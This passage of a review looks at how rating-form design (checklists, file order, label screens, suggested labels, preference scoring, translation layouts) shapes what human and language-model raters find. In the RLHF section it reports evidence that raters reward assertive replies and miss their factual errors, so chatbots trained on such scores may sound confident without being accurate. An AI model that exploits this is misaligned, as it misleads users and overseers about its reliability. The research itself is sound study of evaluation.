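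To separate the effects of credibility, availability and ambiguity, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the fault tree's supposed source was. They also watched people list causes of a fault from memory, which isolates availability, and sort given causes into categories, which reveals ambiguity. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity made it worse wherever the tree's designers could not remove overlaps between categories. Participants had clear ideas of what a credible fault tree should look like, but credibility accounted for none of the shortfall in the residual category.

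This suggests that adding "this list may be incomplete" to a rating form will do little, since excessive trust in the list was not the cause. Sharper definitions should reduce misfiling, but they would not help a rater who never thinks of the unlisted failure.

*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* offers another explanation. People may start by giving every printed category an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. In five studies, people's judgments depended in this way on how the possibilities were divided. The bias was weaker among people who knew the subject well, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

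A pull towards equal shares probably can't explain all of the car results. An equal share among four printed categories is 25%, so the pull would explain why students put less than 46.8% under "all other problems", but not why they went down to 14%. They probably also didn't think of some of the missing causes. The pull may matter more when a developer asks raters to estimate which failures are most common, because splitting "incorrect information" into "wrong number" and "wrong name" could then raise the total for factual errors without any change in the model.

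### Telling reviewers what to look for

Many software companies have programmers review one another's code changes before adding them to a product. Reviewers comment in their own words on whatever looks wrong, so code review resembles rating on an open form. It is also easy to study in experiments, because researchers can write realistic code and plant the bugs themselves.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, had 150 people, most of them software engineers, review 160 lines of code for registering website users. The code had two security flaws. It copied the user's email address and unencrypted password into a log file when the database returned an error, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. The researchers randomly assigned the reviewers to four groups. One group got no special instructions. The other three were told that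 the researchers were interested in security and read a definition of a software vulnerability. One of these three also got a 22-question security checklist, and another also got seven questions chosen to fit this code. Both checklists covered the two flaws.

| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
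| Same, with 22-question checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Same, with 7-question checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

In the study by Braz and colleagues, about 24% of reviewers without security instructions found at least one flaw, compared with 72% of those who had them, which is a large effect for a few lines of text. The paper reports that instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and the share who found one roughly tripled. Several of the uninstructed reviewers who missed the password in the log said afterwards that they had been concentrating on other things, such as whether the code was readable.

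An earlier experiment by Braz and other colleagues supports the same conclusion. Developers who had missed a common security flaw got a warning that the code contained one, and a good number of them then found it. But they were reading the code for the second time, which may have helped by itself. The 2022 experiment avoids this problem because each group read the code only once.

The researchers detected no benefit from the checklists, but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of 10 percentage points, and perhaps one of 20. Some reviewers ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review, although the software warned them about unanswered questions. Others said it helped, including one who noticed the password only after a checklist item prompted them to recheck the log.

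Other experiments on checklists give mixed results. Braz and colleagues cite one by Oladele and Adedayo in which undergraduates with a checklist found more problems than undergraduates who read the code in their own way, and raised half as many false alarms. Akinola and Osofisan, who also studied students, found no significant difference in efficiency between the two methods.

Similar experiments have used requirements documents, which describe what a program should do before anyone writes it. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, studied reviewers who independently searched such documents for faults. Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, repeated the work with the original materials. They compared unaided reading, a checklist, and scenarios, which direct a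 reviewer to search for a particular class of fault. According to Braz and colleagues, neither team found that a checklist significantly changed the number of defects reviewers detected. Lanubile and Visaggio's results differed in part from the original ones. Since the teams seem to agree about checklists, the difference probably concerns the scenarios or the meetings where reviewers pooled their findings, which makes the case for assigning each reviewer a class of fault less secure.

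The security experiment compared a checklist with an instruction that already named a broad class of flaw, so it provides little evidence about replacing a blank page with a list. It does suggest that if raters are already asked to check the facts, splitting "factual error" into ten subtypes may not help them find many more errors. The subtypes could still be useful for counting errors.

### The order of the files

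A reviewer can also miss a defect because of where it appears. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) planted two bugs in a set of five short files. One bug denied customers at membership level 2 the 10% discount promised in the accompanying description. The other left out an instruction to stop after calculating British shipping costs, so the program went on to double them. One randomly chosen group of participants saw the file with the discount bug first and the file with the shipping bug last. For the other group, those two files were swapped. A bug counted as found only if the reviewer wrote a comment near it that described it clearly, so the results don't separate noticing a bug from recording it.

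| Planted bug | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Doubled shipping cost | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The gap for the discount bug is hard to attribute to chance (p = 0.011). The gap for the shipping bug could easily be chance (p = 0.346), but position may still have mattered. Given the number of participants, the data are compatible with a true effect anywhere from about 10 points in favour of the last file to about 28 points in favour of the first. The experiment therefore can't establish that position matters more for one bug than for the other.

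*Does Order Matter?* (2026), another study of file order, cites the experiment as finding that bugs in the first file were 64% more likely to be detected. The experiment actually found 64% lower odds of detection in the last file, and that figure applied only to the discount bug.

Fregnan and colleagues also recorded which files were on the screen. The first file was visible for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, so reviewers had more opportunity to look at the first. More than 70% of reviewers said the position of each bug had not influenced whether they found it. If raters are also unaware of the effect of position, a developer can't discover the problem by asking them.

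Real projects show a similar pattern. In 219,476 sets of changes to 138 popular Java projects, files later in the list tended to get fewer comments, even after adjusting for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test. The correlation was weak, at about −0.2. This evidence is much less direct than the experiment because the file order was not randomized and the number of real defects in each file is unknown.

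The survey results concerned the order of answer options, while the code experiment concerns the order of the material being inspected. A rating form also affects the order in which raters see the replies in a batch or the turns of a long conversation. If raters' attention declines as they read, failures that tend to occur late in a conversation will appear rarer than they are. Shuffling whole conversations would spread the decline evenly over a batch, but it would not help within a conversation, where the turns have to stay in order.

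### Looking and recognising

A reviewer may miss a defect because they never look at it, or because they look at it without recognising that anything is wrong. Eye tracking can sometimes distinguish these cases, but time on screen can't.

The best-known example is an experiment by Drew, Vo and Wolfe (2013), summarised in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*. Twenty-four experienced radiologists searched five CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. Each scan had 100 to 500 images and an average of ten nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. It was 48 times the size of an average nodule and faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the radiologists did not report seeing it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of these 20 had looked directly at it.

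The chance of noticing a failure, which was one step in the earlier formula, can therefore be divided in two:

P(noticed) = P(looked) × P(recognised, if looked)

If the four radiologists who reported the gorilla had also looked directly at it, then 16 of the 24 looked and a quarter of those 16 recognised it. At that rate, only 6 would have reported the gorilla even if all 24 had looked. Most of the radiologists who missed it, 12 of 20, had looked directly at it.

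Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. The gorilla is an extreme case because it has no medical meaning and was dark, whereas the radiologists were searching for bright spots. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, identified five radiology studies of the effect, some of which used unexpected findings that would matter to a patient, such as a large breast mass.

Something similar could happen with the café reply. A rater could read the sentence calling the plan "wonderful" and still not see the flattery as a fault, even if the sentence were highlighted.

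Recognizing a defect can also depend on knowledge that a label doesn't provide. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, most reviewers who had a checklist but missed the use of MD5 attributed this to a lack of knowledge. One had considered MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice. People are not always right about why they missed something, but this explanation is plausible, and it suggests that longer lists can help only so much. For example, a rater who has the category "unsafe medical advice" may still miss such advice if they don't know it is unsafe.

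### Defects outside the named type

If naming a type of defect directs attention to it, reviewers might miss more defects of other types. The gorilla experiment seems to show this, but all 24 radiologists were searching for nodules. Without a comparison group asked to report anything unusual, we can't tell how much the search contributed to their missing the gorilla. Braz and colleagues planted only security flaws, so their experiment doesn't settle the question either. Reviewers who concentrated on security may have missed more of the ordinary bugs that a real program contains, or they may have read the code more carefully.

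Spadini and colleagues (2020) showed programmers code in which an earlier reviewer's comment pointed out one bug. They expected the programmers to search for more bugs of that type and overlook others. According to Fregnan and colleagues' summary, the comment reminded programmers of a type of bug they usually don't look for, without making them miss other types. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) says that existing comments can also mislead reviewers through availability, but in Fregnan and colleagues' summary this was the study's hypothesis, not its result. Raters who open a translation with pre-marked errors are in much the same position as these programmers, although they may have less freedom to add their own comments.

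Finding one defect might also make people stop looking for others. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* reports that noticing one abnormality in an image can make radiologists less likely to notice more, an effect known as satisfaction of search. Fregnan and colleagues found no sign of this effect in their code experiment. Of the 106 reviewers, 26 found both bugs, close to the roughly 25 expected if finding one did not affect the chance of finding the other.

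One possible reason for the difference is that a radiologist who finds a tumour may feel they have answered the doctor's question, while a code reviewer expects to comment on several things. Rating forms vary in the same way. A rater who only has to pass or fail a reply can stop at the first serious error, leaving any later ones unrecorded, while one who has to mark every error span has a reason to continue, at least until the extra work becomes tiresome.

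Based on the evidence so far, naming a broad class of defect that people would otherwise neglect can greatly increase how often they find it. The benefit of more detailed lists is uncertain. There is weaker evidence that naming one type of defect makes people miss others, and the experiment that tested this most directly found no such effect. However, the code reviewers in these experiments could comment on anything they noticed, while raters with a closed form cannot.

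Even if a label did distract raters from other failures, it could be worth having. For example, a hypothetical batch of replies might contain 30 wrong sums and 60 cases of flattery. If a label for wrong sums raised their detection rate from 21% to 61%, as the security instruction alone did for MD5, raters would find 12 more of them. They would find fewer failures in total only if the detection rate for flattery fell by more than 20 percentage points, or 12 of the 60 cases. Even a smaller fall could make the label not worth having if flattery does more harm than wrong sums.

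Radiologists face this choice with incidental findings, which are abnormalities that may matter to the patient but are not what the scan was for, such as a lung nodule on a scan for pneumonia. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* explains that radiologists train to detect these findings and may have specific search strategies for them. The profession also expects radiologists to report what they find. However, many incidental findings need no action, and reporting them can lead to needless worry and treatment. A rating team that asks raters to report every oddity in a chatbot's replies would similarly have to spend time sorting real failures from harmless oddities.

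## Experiments on labelling screens and suggested labels

People who label text for AI developers, unlike code reviewers, usually have to choose from a set of buttons. Several research teams have shown raters the same texts with the buttons arranged differently and compared the labels. Many of the texts are tweets or web pages rather than AI outputs, but raters sort both into fixed categories in much the same way.

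### Five screens for the same tweets

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had 917 US crowd workers label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The workers first read a tutorial with definitions and examples. It defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred of a group or aims to humiliate or insult its members, and offensive language as language that some people would find highly offensive but that falls short of hate speech. Although the second definition excludes hate speech, workers also read in the tutorial that a tweet could contain both.

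The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of five screen designs. Each worker labelled up to 50 tweets, and each tweet received three ratings on each design.

| Screen design | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| One select-all screen with both labels and "neither" | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
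| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The select-all screen produced the lowest share of both labels, as select-all lists did in the Pew and student surveys. Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common design in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. A project that switched from it to the fourth design would get 25% more hate speech labels from the same tweets.

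With only two labels on the screen, workers can hardly have overlooked one. Kern and colleagues suggest that some workers stopped after ticking one label, perhaps favouring hate speech because its button came first. Seeing two labels side by side may also make people exaggerate the difference between them. The definitions may have contributed too, since they gave a worker who had just ticked "hate speech" a reason to think "offensive language" no longer applied. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the researchers regret not including a version with the buttons in reverse order.

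Tweets are short, so workers probably noticed the insults whichever screen they used. The designs therefore seem to have affected what workers judged hateful or offensive, and what they recorded, more than what they noticed. Nobody established the correct labels, so the higher counts are not necessarily more accurate. Some of the gaps are also small. For hate speech, the rate on the select-all screen is only 1.4 percentage points below the nearest alternative. That is about two standard errors if every label is treated as independent, and probably less because each worker labelled dozens of tweets.

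### Which question comes first

In an earlier experiment with the same two labels, workers who saw both on one screen marked 41.3% of tweets as hate speech and 40.0% as offensive (Beck, Eckman, Chew and Kreuter 2022, as reported by Kern and colleagues). The share marked offensive was higher than in either two-screen version, and the share marked hate speech was between the shares in those two versions. Putting both labels on one screen therefore doesn't always lead workers to apply fewer labels.

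The two experiments agree better about order, at least for hate speech:

| Comparison | Hate speech, asked first | Hate speech, asked second | Offensive, asked first | Offensive, asked second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, two screens per tweet | 46.6% | 39.3% | 33.8% | 35.4% |
| 2023, two screens per tweet | 29.6% | 28.2% | 58.5% | 58.8% |
| 2023, separate rounds | 33.5% | 31.8% | 59.0% | 54.4% |

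Workers reported more hate speech in all three comparisons when they were asked about it first, although the gap was large only in 2022. Perhaps people who dislike a tweet use the first label offered to show their disapproval, and feel less need for the stronger label once they have marked the tweet as offensive. If raters of chatbot replies do the same, they will assign some failures to whichever error type comes first, even though those failures belong under another.

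Offensive language shows no such pattern, except that workers reported less of it on their second pass through the tweets, which Kern and colleagues attribute to fatigue. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a thesis that includes the 2022 experiment, reports a follow-up in which workers became slightly less likely to label tweets as hateful or offensive as the task went on. They may have grown tired or become used to the language.

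### Models trained on the labels

Kern and colleagues also tested whether screen design affects AI systems that learn from the labels. They trained separate versions of BERT, an older language model that developers often adapt for sorting text, on each screen's labels for 2,250 of the tweets. They then tested the models on the other 750 tweets, using labels from all five screens as the answer key. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success rates on tweets with and without a given label.

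For offensive language, the models that learned from the select-all screen scored 77.2%, while the others scored 79.2% to 80.2%. For hate speech, they ranked fourth with 69.0%, and scores ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%. Kern and colleagues call the select-all models the best at detecting hate speech, but this is true only on their other measure, ROC-AUC, where these models scored 0.806 and the next design scored 0.803.

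A low score here means disagreement with the combined raters, who may themselves be wrong. For offensive language, the select-all labels disagreed most with labels from the other screens, which could have put models trained on select-all labels at a disadvantage. However, models generally did no better when tested on labels from the same screen as their training labels.

### Language models as raters of the same tweets

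In 2023, Kern and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew whether task design affects language models in the same way. Thomas Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* by having seven models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 versions of the task. The versions differed in how they requested the two labels (in separate prompts, or in one prompt with either label first), whether they presented tweets singly or in batches of six, and whether they requested a confidence score. Each model went through each version three times.

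A model's labels agreed closely when it repeated the same version of the form (median kappa 0.91), but less closely when it labelled the same tweets on a different version (median kappa 0.76). A developer who only reruns a language-model rater on the same form would therefore miss most of the form's effect on its labels.

Across all combinations of model and version, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Much of this range came from the choice of model. Averaged over all versions, GPT-5.4 applied the label to 18.6% of tweets and GPT-4o-mini to 39.8%. The version mattered too, but not in the same way for every model. Presenting six tweets at a time had these effects, in percentage points:

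| Model | Effect on hate speech share | Effect on offensive share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.3 | −4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.6 | −0.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 | −5.5 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | −2.2 | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +11.0 | −20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −4.2 | −5.3 |
| Llama 4 | −0.8 | −5.9 |

No single adjustment would correct for batching, and changing the form could even reverse a comparison between two models' verdicts. Reiter and colleagues calculate that an estimate of offensive language has a margin of error of about ±1.5 percentage points from sampling alone, but ±12.8 points when they include variation between runs, versions and models. Variation between runs accounts for very little of the increase.

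Language models appear to be more sensitive to design than people are. Excluding versions that requested confidence scores, the share of tweets the models labelled as offensive had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points across versions, and the share labelled as hate speech had one of 5.1. For people using Kern and colleagues' five screens, the figures were 3.3 and 2.7. Some of the models' versions presented six tweets at once, which no human screen did, so part of the difference may come from the choice of versions. On individual tweets, the models were at least as consistent as people. Agreement between the majority labels from any two human screens ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech, on a measure similar to kappa. However, different people used each screen, which lowers agreement regardless of design.

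Requesting both labels together lowered people's reports of offensive language by about 6 points but raised the models' reports by 2.7 points when offensive language came first. Reiter and colleagues conclude that developers can't use human experiments to predict how a language model will respond. This is sensible advice, but people could tick one label and leave the other blank, whereas the models had to give an explicit answer for each. The models' combined prompt was therefore closer to an item-by-item form, which also tends to get more yeses from people.

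The researchers also tested whether a model's stated confidence could warn a developer that a label depends on the form. They conclude that it can't replace comparing several versions of the form, but some of their figures are more encouraging. When they paired a tweet whose offensive-language label changed between versions with one whose label stayed the same, GPT-5.4 was less confident about the first tweet in 93% of pairs, and GPT-4o-mini in 71%. Confidence predicted less well whether a model would agree with people, and asking for it changed the labels.

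None of the seven models is from Anthropic or Google. Judging offensiveness leaves more room for interpretation than checking a sum, so the results are more informative about how a language model would rate flattery than about how it would rate arithmetic.

### Longer lists of labels

Error taxonomies usually have more than two entries. *Interface Design for Crowdsourcing Hierarchical Multi-Label Text Annotations* (Stureborg, Dhingra and Yang, 2023) used 24 labels to sort passages from anti-vaccination websites. Five were broad concerns, such as "untrustworthy actors", and the other 19 were narrower concerns within these, such as "profit motives". The researchers labelled 200 passages themselves to create an answer key, then compared six ways of presenting the labels to crowd workers, giving each the same total budget.

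Recall is the share of the concerns in the answer key that workers ticked, and precision is the share of their ticks that matched the key. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers calculated each measure separately for every label and then averaged, so the figures in a row don't fit the formula exactly.

| Presentation | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
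| One worker sees all narrow labels in a flat list | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| One worker sees all labels as a hierarchy | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Several workers each see a random group of narrow labels | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Several workers each see a group of related narrow labels | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Same, but each worker first answers yes or no about the broad concern | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
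| Workers label the broad concerns, then others label narrow ones only where the broad one applies | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

Dividing the flat list into short groups of related labels raised recall from 0.54 to 0.71 with little loss of precision. Workers ticked an average of 1.5 labels per passage when the list was split among them and 0.9 when one worker saw all of it. The surveys had found a similar increase in answers to item-by-item questions, but they had no answer key. This experiment had one, and it showed that workers given shorter lists found real concerns they otherwise missed, although more than half of the ticks were still wrong.

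Precision also fell to 0.23 when labels were grouped at random, although these groups were about as short as the related ones. Stureborg and colleagues suggest that seeing related labels together helps workers understand the distinctions between them. For example, a worker who sees "poor-quality research" without "too little research" beside it may tick it for any complaint about research. Similarly, if an error taxonomy has "wrong number" but no "wrong name", raters might use "wrong number" for other factual errors.

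The two-stage design had the best F1, mainly because workers saw many fewer passages to which none of their labels applied. People who expect to find something seem to tick labels wrongly on such passages. But recall was slightly lower than with related groups alone. Workers don't look for the narrow concerns unless someone ticks the broad one in the first stage.

Stureborg and colleagues ran the six designs one after another instead of assigning workers at random. Only 10 workers used the flat list and 7 the full hierarchy, compared with 29 to 41 for each of the other designs. This weakens one of the paper's most striking results, that seeing the hierarchy raised F1 by 0.40 on the hardest labels the researchers had agreed on. Differences between designs also shrank when the researchers took a majority vote of three workers.

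A long list can also bring out categories that raters rarely think of on their own. Yung and Demberg (2024), in *On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation*, studied how people interpret the connection between two statements with no linking word, such as "John missed the bus" and "He was late to work". Workers on an earlier project had typed a word that fitted between the statements, such as "therefore", then chosen a more precise one if necessary. Yung and Demberg had workers relabel the same items, about 6,500 in total, by choosing from 28 linking words.

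Workers gave an average of 6.3 different labels per item with the list and 4.3 without it. When Yung and Demberg combined the answers into one label per item, half of the scheme's broader categories never appeared without the list, but all of them appeared with it. All 60 workers who had done enough of both versions to compare used a wider range of categories with the list. The effect was the opposite in the election survey, where listing five issues nearly eliminated all others from the answers. The 28 linking words covered every category in the scheme, so the list reminded workers of rare answers without excluding any.

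The extra variety may include mistakes. Agreement fell, as an average of 40% of workers chose the most popular label for an item instead of 51%, and haphazard clicking on a long list would have the same effect. The two rounds were also about three years apart, and the workers only partly overlapped. Open forms steer people towards certain categories too. Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues (2023), in *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations*, found this in both of the tasks they compared, which let people express the connection between 1,200 pairs of statements in natural language.

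### Checking suggested labels

Software can fill in labels before a person sees them, leaving the rater to accept or reject each suggestion. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,784 crowd workers. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions from a company report and a figure supposedly from an AI system. The worker had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the suggestions by hand, so they controlled which ones were wrong.

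Each worker checked ten suggestions, and the researchers randomly varied three things. Some workers had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to mark it as incorrect. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the workers could also earn a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored workers only on the last seven suggestions, four of which were wrong.

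The opening suggestions and the bonus made no meaningful difference. Workers who had to enter a correct value rejected fewer suggestions, so they accepted more wrong ones but mistakenly rejected fewer correct ones. Overall accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the researchers found no difference after adjusting for workers' characteristics.

Beck and colleagues attribute the missed errors to effort. Accepting a suggestion took one click, while rejecting it meant finding another number in the table and typing it. Survey respondents have similarly avoided answering yes when it led to more questions. But the experiment didn't isolate the effect of effort, and searching for a correct value may also have changed workers' minds. A worker who suspected a mistake but found that the right figure matched the suggestion would accept it, which would explain why workers wrongly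 rejected fewer correct suggestions. One who couldn't find a better figure may have given up and accepted the suggestion despite the suspicion.

The same problem could arise on a form that asks raters to rewrite every faulty sentence in a chatbot's reply. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group flag errors and another correct them, so that reporting an error takes no more effort than accepting the text.

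Workers also caught some kinds of error more often than others. They caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of suggestions that broke one of the rules for which figures counted, although the rules were on every screen. As with the outdated password protection in the code review, having the relevant rule available did not ensure that people could apply it.

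Workers who had expressed more scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Fewer than half of the workers had taken that survey, and the researchers could not randomly assign attitudes, so something else about the sceptics may explain their better results.

All the workers saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better or worse without them. Checking agreement among raters would not settle this either. Beck and colleagues point out that raters who see the same suggestion may all accept the same mistake, which makes the labels look better than they are.

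### Overall scores and preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train chatbots on people's ratings of replies. Some of the rating forms have no field for errors, only a choice between two replies or an overall score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, calls interface design "more of an art than a science" because the effects of subtle changes are not well studied.

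*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) estimates how much each of ten types of error lowers a text's overall score. One group of crowd workers scored 900 texts, most of them written by language models, from 1 to 5. Another group answered yes or no to whether each text contained each type of error. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest effect on the score, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request had much smaller effects.

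People may have thought factual errors less serious, or they may have missed them, since finding a factual error can mean looking something up, while a refusal is obvious. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write in a cautious or an assertive tone. Crowd workers again checked the replies for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves.

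| Tone of reply | Factual errors: crowd workers | Factual errors: researchers | Misrepresented request: crowd workers | Misrepresented request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowd workers found the fewest factual errors in assertive replies, where the researchers found the most. The ranking reversed because workers overlooked more errors in some kinds of reply than in others. In Pew's survey experiment, by contrast, the form changed the size of the answers but hardly changed their ranking. A developer who used the crowd workers' labels to choose between a cautious chatbot and an assertive one could pick the less accurate one.

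The researchers' ranking is less certain than the gap between the two sets of counts. The sample covered five styles, including two that varied the complexity of the language, so each percentage is probably based on about 60 replies or fewer. The researchers were also testing their own hypothesis. Still, chance is very unlikely to explain a difference between 2.2% and 24.6%.

The workers' form had a question about factual errors, and they were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They still didn't report most of these errors, probably because they didn't notice them rather than because they couldn't find a label. The missed errors also complicate the first experiment, because some texts that the crowd workers marked as free of factual errors must have contained some. This would make factual errors seem to matter less to the overall score than they did.

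A rater's general impression can affect the error labels too. Hosking and colleagues showed workers replies that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers rightly marked them as irrelevant, but also marked them more often as factually wrong or self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the prompt. On a real form, one obvious failure might inflate the counts of several others.

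More assertive replies also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Training on such scores could make a chatbot sound more confident without making it more accurate. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of perceived quality. They call this preliminary evidence because the models differed in other ways.

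More recent work also gives reason to doubt that preference data record stable opinions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that changes to the interface and to raters' training altered the preferences people stated, even when the underlying rewards were the same. Raters in that study compared sequences of actions rather than texts. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent raters from existing data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. This result concerns the choice of raters rather than the design of the form, but it suggests that many of the verdicts were already unstable.

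A redesigned screen doesn't necessarily improve agreement between raters. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, consulted six trained raters and gave them a more readable screen on which they could highlight words that appeared in both an article and its summaries. Agreement, measured by average kappa, fell from 0.59 to 0.46. The new screen also required raters to rank several summaries instead of choosing one, and agreement rose to 0.52 over the last 100 ratings, so unfamiliarity and a harder task may explain the fall. All six raters said highlighting was useful, although one never used it, so asking raters whether they like a form is a poor substitute for studying how they use it.

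### Adding or removing one category

A direct test of an error category would randomly assign raters to a form with the category or the same form without it, and have everyone read the same language-model outputs. None of the experiments described here does this. Kern and colleagues kept both labels on every form, and Stureborg and colleagues mostly rearranged the same labels. Yung and Demberg added a whole list at once and used texts not written by language models.

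Hosking and colleagues asked workers to check replies for a list of errors and give each reply an overall score. They compared these scores with those from workers who never saw the list. The scores from workers who had seen the list correlated more closely with almost every type of error. Hosking and colleagues take this as confirmation that checking for specific errors influences people's overall judgement.

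That influence is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates it. The workers who had seen the list supplied both the error labels and their own scores, while the other scores came from different people. Someone who notices a wrong date will probably mark it as an error and lower the score, but someone else may score the same reply without noticing the date. The correlation between labels and scores would therefore be higher when the same workers supplied both, even if the list had no effect.

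The average scores don't have this problem, and they differed little between the groups. In the first experiment, they differed by at most 0.13 points on the five-point scale for any of the four models or the human-written texts, but this was enough to move MPT 30B ahead of Falcon 40B into first place. The scores of individual replies can change more than the averages do. Error labels from a third group of raters would have made it possible to check whether the list led people to penalise replies containing the listed errors.

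## Machine translation: the same outputs rated on different forms

Machine translation researchers often have several groups of people rate the same outputs on different forms. Most of these studies use translations from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where people rate the output of systems submitted by companies and universities. The studies change the form's layout, drop the error categories altogether, or show raters errors that software has already marked. None of them adds or removes just one category either.

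### Single sentences and whole articles

Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. They based this claim on scores that bilingual crowd workers gave to single sentences from the WMT 2017 test. The average scores for the machine's translations and the professionals' did not differ significantly, which is how the team defined parity.

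In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested whether showing one sentence at a time had hidden the machine's errors. They showed professional translators the same two translations, sometimes as single sentences and sometimes as whole news articles of about eight sentences. One group saw the Chinese original and chose the translation that better expressed its meaning. Another group saw only the English and chose the better text. Raters could declare a tie.

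| Question | Text shown | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the original meaning | Single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| | Whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Better English | Single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| | Whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

Raters who judged meaning had no clear preference when they saw single sentences (p = 0.244), much like Microsoft's crowd workers. When they saw whole articles, they preferred the professional translation (p < 0.05). The study differed from Microsoft's in using professionals instead of crowd workers and choices instead of scores. But since single sentences still produced no clear preference, the change of layout is the most likely reason that whole articles did.

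The sentence result for meaning comes from only two raters, because Läubli and colleagues discarded the sentence ratings of the other two, who had also read the articles containing those sentences. The remaining two preferred the machine for 50% of sentences but only 36% of articles, so the shift isn't just a difference between raters.

One of the articles was about an app whose name the professional translator always rendered as "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" within six sentences. A rater who sees only one of those sentences can't notice that the name changes, whatever labels the form offers. The layout therefore affected what raters noticed as well as what they wrote down. Kappa for the question about meaning was almost the same with sentences (0.14) as with articles (0.13), so agreement between raters didn't reveal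 this effect.

Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, which made it prone to this kind of inconsistency. Systems that read the whole document may be more consistent, but raters would still need to see the whole document to find out.

*On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues, 2021) compares ratings from two WMT campaigns that used different screens. When raters saw the entire document at once, they agreed more about its overall quality but took considerably longer. Other differences between the campaigns may have contributed to these results.

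### One translation on three forms

Läubli and colleagues asked only which translation was better. Most translation studies use one of three more detailed forms. To illustrate them, suppose a German medicine leaflet tells patients to take their tablets twice a day with water, but not on an empty stomach, and a machine translates this as "Take in the tablets twice a week with water." The translation has an awkward phrase ("Take in") and a wrong word ("week" for "day"), and it omits the warning about an empty stomach.

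On a direct assessment form, the rater moves a slider between 0 and 100. A score of 30 doesn't show what was wrong with the translation.

On a form that follows **Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)**, the rater highlights each error span, then chooses a severity and a type from a fixed error taxonomy. A minor error is a matter of style, grammar or word choice that could be better, while a major one seriously changes the meaning or makes the text hard to read. The rater gives no overall score. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), which adapted MQM for machine translation, is the source of the usual formula:

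score = −5 × (number of major errors) − 1 × (number of minor errors)
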